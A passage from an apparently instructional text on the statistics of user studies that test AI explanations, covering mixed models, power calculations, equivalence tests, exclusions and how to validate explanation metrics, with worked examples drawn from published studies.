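| Sparse group does better than dense group but not baseline group | Sparsity ranks the counterfactuals correctly, but even the better ones add nothing to examples |
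| Sparse and dense groups do equally well, and better than baseline group | Counterfactuals help, but sparsity is a poor guide to which ones |
| Dense group does better than sparse group | Optimising for sparsity may make counterfactuals less useful |

If the sparse or dense group does better than the baseline group but no better than the placebo group, extra attention could explain the benefit. Adding groups with two and four changes would show whether any effect of sparsity is gradual or starts at a particular number of changes.

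## How to analyse the results

The analysis should estimate how much an explanation would improve new people's accuracy on new cases. In the mineral study, the main estimate is the difference in accuracy between the sparse and dense groups, and the other estimates compare each group with the baseline. Results that held only for the study's participants and its 24 test samples would be of little use, because a real lender or laboratory will explain other decisions to other people.

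### A model with terms for people and cases

Researchers can estimate the difference with a logistic mixed model. It is logistic because each answer is either right or wrong, so the model predicts the odds of a right one. It is mixed because it separates the effect of the explanation from random variation between the people and cases that happened to be in the study. For two groups that answer the same test cases, the model is

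$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(y_{ij}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1c_i+u_i+v_j+w_jc_i$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if participant $i$ answers case $j$ correctly, and $c_i$ is +½ in the explanation group and −½ in the comparison group. The effect of the explanation is $\beta_1$. Some people are better at the task than others ($u_i$), some cases are easier than others ($v_j$), and the explanation may help more on some cases than on others ($w_j$). The data should have one row per answer instead of one per participant.

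*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) works out which terms a statistical model can include for each kind of experiment. When each person is in only one group, nobody takes the test both with and without the explanation, so the model can't include a term for how much the explanation helps each person.

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is hard to interpret by itself. A value of 0.44 raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, but from 90% to only about 93%. Researchers should therefore use the model to predict average accuracy in each group and report the difference in percentage points.

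If the same people answer with and without explanations, the statistical model also needs a term that lets the benefit vary from person to person. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated how well they understood visualisations, with and without a language model's explanation. The explanations raised the ratings by about 0.35 points on average, but the benefit had a standard deviation of 0.49 across people. If the benefit followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants would have felt they understood less with the explanation. The pre-registered statistical model assumed the same benefit for everyone, which can make the average look more certain than it is.

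Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found in simulations that leaving out such terms can produce far too many false positives. They recommend including every such term the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object that the fullest model can make real effects harder to detect. The mineral study can largely avoid this dispute because each comparison between two groups has only one such term, $w_j$, and conclusions about new cases depend on it.

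In the Alien Zoo experiment on plausible counterfactuals, Kuhl and colleagues used a model in which the differences between players' alien counts stay the same in every round. But packs multiply, so these differences grow as the game goes on. Because the model has no term for that growth, the p-value of 0.017 for the changing gap between the groups is probably too small.

### Leaving out the test cases

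Many researchers calculate a score for each participant and compare the groups' averages with a t-test. This treats the test cases as the only ones that matter. For two groups of $n$ people who all answer the same $q$ cases, the formula that Judd and colleagues give for the standard error of the difference can be rewritten as

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{2s^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{q}$$

The standard deviation of people's scores within a group is $s$, and the standard deviation of the explanation's benefit across cases is $\tau$. A t-test on people's scores leaves out the variation between cases, $\tau$.

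Suppose each group has 100 people, the test has 24 cases, $s$ is 17 percentage points and $\tau$ is 10. If the explanation group does 5 points better, the t-test gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a p-value of about 0.04. Including the second part raises the standard error to 3.2 points and the p-value to about 0.11. The smaller standard error is correct for new people who answer the same 24 cases, but it overstates the evidence about other cases.

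Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because $n$ appears only in the first part of the formula. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that the chance of detecting a real effect usually levels off below 100%, sometimes far below, as participants are added. The remedy is to use more test cases, or cases that differ less from one another.

Results often vary between cases. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations for clinical decisions, found that its models fitted significantly better when they included terms for both the image and the participant.

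The model also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of some larger set. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that people who recommend using many stimuli often pay little attention to how researchers choose them. The researchers in the mineral study pick test samples by rules, such as not letting any single reading predict too many outputs. The results therefore apply to other samples that meet those rules, which may not be typical of the samples the machine would receive.

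Each participant studies counterfactuals from one of three generators, which are too few to estimate how much generators vary in general. The analysis should therefore include a separate term for each generator and test whether the effect of sparsity differs between them. Its conclusions should be limited to those three generators.

### How many participants

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much people's scores vary. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study with $n$ people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

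$$\delta=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups. The experiment with heatmaps at four levels of correctness shows how sensitive this calculation is. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which is what they would get if people's scores were spread evenly between 35% and 95%. Scores in the 100% and 85% groups varied more than that.

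| | Standard deviations (points) | People per group | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 17.3 and 17.3 | 50 | 8.6 |
| As observed, 100% and 85% correct | 23.7 and 17.9 | 51 | 10.3 |
| As observed, with a larger sample | 23.7 and 17.9 | 125 | 6.6 |

The observed difference between these groups was 6.6 points. If that were the true difference, a study of this size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of getting a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 125 people per group, or about 159 per group with a two-sided test.

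The planned standard deviation was too low because people tended either to work out the rule or to guess. If half the participants guess and the other half answer correctly 95% of the time, scores on 20 questions have a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to what Baer and colleagues observed with fully correct heatmaps. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to about 23, because most of the variation comes from real differences between people.

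A new study should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision, rather than 6.6 points, since that estimate is very uncertain. For the mineral study, this difference might be two more correct answers out of 24, or 8.3 points. With a standard deviation of 24 points and a two-sided test, detecting it would take about 130 people per group, or 520 in total.

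These numbers don't account for variation between test cases. Suppose the benefit of fully correct heatmaps over 85% correct ones varied from curve to curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone saw the same 20 curves. With 125 people per group, the chance of detecting a 6.6-point difference that holds for new curves would be about 60% instead of 80%. Even with unlimited participants, that chance would not rise much above 90%.

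Judd and colleagues provide an online power calculator that accounts for both people and cases. Murayama, Usami and Sakaki show that in some designs, a power calculation for a simple t-test can replace one for a mixed model, which helps when researchers have only a t value from an earlier study to plan with.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A small study will often find no significant effect even when the explanation is useful. To claim that two explanations are about equally good, researchers have to show that any difference between them is smaller than a margin, $\Delta$, set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

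A non-inferiority test asks whether one explanation could be worse than another by the margin or more. If $d$ is the observed difference (negative when the explanation does worse), the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{d+\Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

A large positive value rules out a loss as big as the margin. Baer and colleagues used a margin of ten points and ran this test alongside an ordinary one, which gives four possible conclusions:

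| | Loss of ten points or more ruled out | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Significant loss | Small but detectable loss | Meaningful loss |
| No significant loss | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful loss" is slightly too strong. Baer and colleagues applied it to the loss between 85% and 70% correctness, which they estimated at 8.1 points (confidence interval 1.9 to 14.2). The loss is real, but it could be well below the margin.

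An equivalence test also checks the other direction. At the usual 5% level, two explanations count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

The margin should depend on how the explanation will be used, for example on how many extra mistakes a loan officer could tolerate. It should also be well below the known benefit of the better explanation. If that explanation raises accuracy by eight points over no explanation and the margin is ten points, another explanation could pass the test without helping at all.

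Alternatively, a Bayesian analysis produces a range of probable values for the difference, from which researchers can calculate the probability that it falls within the margin. Lukassen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of their model whenever they found no significant effect on accuracy.

The comparison of counterfactual images with a sorted grid shows why this matters. Sixt and colleagues reported 84.5% accuracy with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid (p = 0.441), and described the two as performing similarly. They gave no confidence interval for the difference. If scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points in each group, the 95% interval would run from roughly −3 to +11 points. (Treating each person's five answers as independent would imply a standard deviation of about 16 points and a slightly narrower interval.)

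With a margin of five points, counterfactuals would pass a non-inferiority test, because the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +9. They would fail an equivalence test, because they could be about nine points better. The data suggest that counterfactuals were not much worse than the grid for these participants, but don't show that the two were equally good. This is only an illustration, since a test proves little if its margin was chosen after seeing the results.

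The uncertainty is far greater for other image attributes, because counterfactuals changed accuracy by anywhere from −17 points for the background to +23 for colour. Treating the five attributes as a sample of those a network might use gives a 95% interval from about −16 to +23 points. Sixt and colleagues chose the attributes deliberately rather than at random, but five would be too few to support a general claim in any case.

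### Exclusions after assignment

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the people assigned to them stay in the analysis. If a confusing explanation leads some participants to give confused answers, removing those participants also removes evidence that the explanation is confusing.

Sixt and colleagues collected complete responses from 80 people in each group. Two annotators then read the written answers and excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group for copying and pasting text or seriously misunderstanding the instructions. The imbalance could be due to chance (p is about 0.06), but it could also mean that counterfactuals were harder to understand.

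The published averages leave these people out. If all 27 had scored 50%, the averages for everyone would be

$$\frac{62\times84.5+18\times50}{80}=76.7\qquad\qquad\frac{71\times80.8+9\times50}{80}=77.3$$

The 3.7-point lead for counterfactuals would become a deficit of about 0.6 points. The published figures don't show how the excluded people scored, but the lead disappears if they averaged 55% or less.

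Another 145 people left or failed checks before finishing, and the researchers replaced them. Replacing people keeps the groups the same size, which can hide that one group lost more people than another.

The safest main analysis includes everyone who was randomly assigned and gave answers, whatever the quality of those answers. Researchers can then repeat it without the people they suspect of answering carelessly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, leaving out nine participants who admitted answering at random or using outside help raised the estimated benefit only from 0.352 to 0.373. If the two analyses give different results, the one that includes everyone should carry more weight. For people who left without answering, researchers can check whether the conclusion holds under pessimistic assumptions about their scores.

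### Several comparisons

With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. With eight tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by eight, the next smallest with 5% divided by seven, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Sixt and colleagues used Bonferroni for their two planned comparisons and Holm for all eight tests after they added the separate attributes.

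The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Fool Me Once?* used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a broad search for effects to follow up, such as comparing many metrics with many outcomes. It is less suitable when a single false positive could lead a developer to adopt the wrong method.

Baer and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, because each comparison addressed a different question. Statisticians disagree about whether that is a good reason, but the three significant losses of accuracy would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. The largest of their p-values was 0.006, and the corrected limit is 0.01.

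In the mineral study, the researchers should name the comparison between sparse and dense counterfactuals as the main one and test it at the full 5% significance level. They can apply Holm's method when comparing each type of counterfactual with the baseline and placebo groups. Any other analysis, such as whether sparsity helps older participants more, should be labelled exploratory.

### When the average describes few people

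McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) discuss a crowd whose average guess of an ox's weight was exactly right, although only one person had guessed that weight. Averages in studies of explanations can be just as unrepresentative. For example, participants shown fully correct heatmaps split into people who predicted well and people who were close to guessing.

Researchers should plot every participant's score. They can also compare the share of people in each group who reach a threshold chosen in advance. In the mineral study, 18 correct answers out of 24 would be a reasonable threshold, because someone who guesses has only about a 1% chance of reaching it and a rule based on a single reading gets at most 15. If sparse counterfactuals raised the average by five points, this comparison would help show whether a few more people had learned the rule or everyone had improved slightly. The average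 should remain the main outcome, because a threshold discards information and makes real differences harder to detect.

A split also violates the usual mixed model's assumption that people's abilities follow a single bell curve. A permutation test is a useful check. It shuffles the group labels among participants thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. It doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, but in this form it accounts only for variation between people, not between test cases.

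### Ratings need their own analysis

Combining accuracy and satisfaction into one score could make an explanation look helpful when people merely liked it, so researchers should analyse and report them separately. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) used separate models for accuracy, confidence and decision time when it compared explanations based on Shapley values (the idea behind SHAP) with a no-explanation baseline. This was partly to detect explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions.

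Ratings also need a different kind of model. On a five-point scale, the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model requires only that the answers have an order. For a rating $r_{ij}$ that participant $i$ gives to explanation $j$, it estimates

$$\log\frac{P(r_{ij}\le k)}{P(r_{ij}>k)}=\theta_k-(\beta c_i+u_i+v_j)$$

The thresholds $\theta_k$ can be any distance apart, and a positive $\beta$ means higher ratings in the explanation group. Lukassen and colleagues used this kind of model for confidence and a logistic one for accuracy. If participants rate the explanations only once, at the end, the model has no $v_j$ and can't estimate a separate $u_i$.

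Several questions about the same explanation often measure one general opinion, as the five ratings did in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. Researchers can average the answers instead of testing each question separately, after checking that a higher number means a better rating for every question.

### Testing whether a metric predicts human results

To validate a metric, researchers need to know whether its scores predict human accuracy. A metric might correctly rank explanations from one method but fail to rank the methods themselves, or the reverse. The comparison of three heatmap methods by Kares and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch for Deletion. A single correlation over all the explanations would mix the two relationships, so the model should separate them:

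$$\log\frac{P(y_{ijm}=1)}{1-P(y_{ijm}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_W(s_{jm}-\bar s_m)+\beta_B\,\bar s_m+u_i+v_j+a_m$$

Here $s_{jm}$ is the metric's score for method $m$'s explanation of case $j$, and $\bar s_m$ is the method's average score. The coefficient $\beta_W$ shows whether people do better with explanations that score above their own method's average. The coefficient $\beta_B$ shows whether they do better with methods that have higher averages, which is what a developer choosing between methods wants to know. The term $a_m$ covers everything else that differs between methods, such as their appearance. Without it, thousands of answers about three methods would look like strong evidence about methods in general.

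Several methods should explain the same cases, so that $v_j$ can account for how hard each case is. Otherwise a metric may seem to predict accuracy only because it gives high scores to explanations of easy cases. If participants study explanations first and take the test without them, as in the mineral study, the metric's score applies to the whole set of explanations that each person studied. Researchers then need many different sets, with scores that vary among sets from the same method.

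*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* used a similar approach to test whether properties such as sparsity predict how clear people find an explanation and how confident it makes them. Testing whether a metric predicts how well people perform requires the same analysis, with their accuracy as the outcome.

A relationship that fits the data well may not hold elsewhere, so the final step is to test its predictions. Researchers fit the model to some methods and datasets, use it to predict human accuracy for others, and compare its errors with those of a model that ignores the metric. With 15 methods, they could leave out each one in turn and predict human accuracy for it from the other 14. The methods left out should differ substantially from the rest, because predicting results for a new setting of a familiar method is an easy test.

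Liedeker and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out counterfactuals from the same dataset and generation method as those used for fitting. The predictions were poor even on this relatively easy test. A new dataset would probably have been harder, because some correlations changed direction between datasets.

Liedeker and colleagues had about 2,000 sets of ratings but only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so collecting more ratings of the same counterfactuals would have helped only a little. They calculated that they would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting that the seven metrics together explained 15% of the variation.

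The most demanding test is to optimise a metric and see whether people perform better. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using a metric learned from human behaviour. Volunteers read short texts with hints about what to look for, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The researchers trained a program on 21,263 of these judgements to predict people's answers from the text and the hints.

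They first tested the program on texts it had not seen. Given two sets of hints for the same text, it picked the one that had led to more accurate judgements 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each set had only about four human judgements, so even a perfect program would have scored well below 100%.

Shu and colleagues then trained a language model to write hints that the program scored highly, and tested the hints on people in a randomised experiment. Participants given these hints were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, at least eight percentage points more than with any alternative. One alternative used the same procedure but replaced the human judgements with about 21,000 from a language model. Raising this metric therefore improved human performance, at least on the task the metric was trained for. Nobody has published a comparable test of sparsity or proximity for counterfactual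 explanations.
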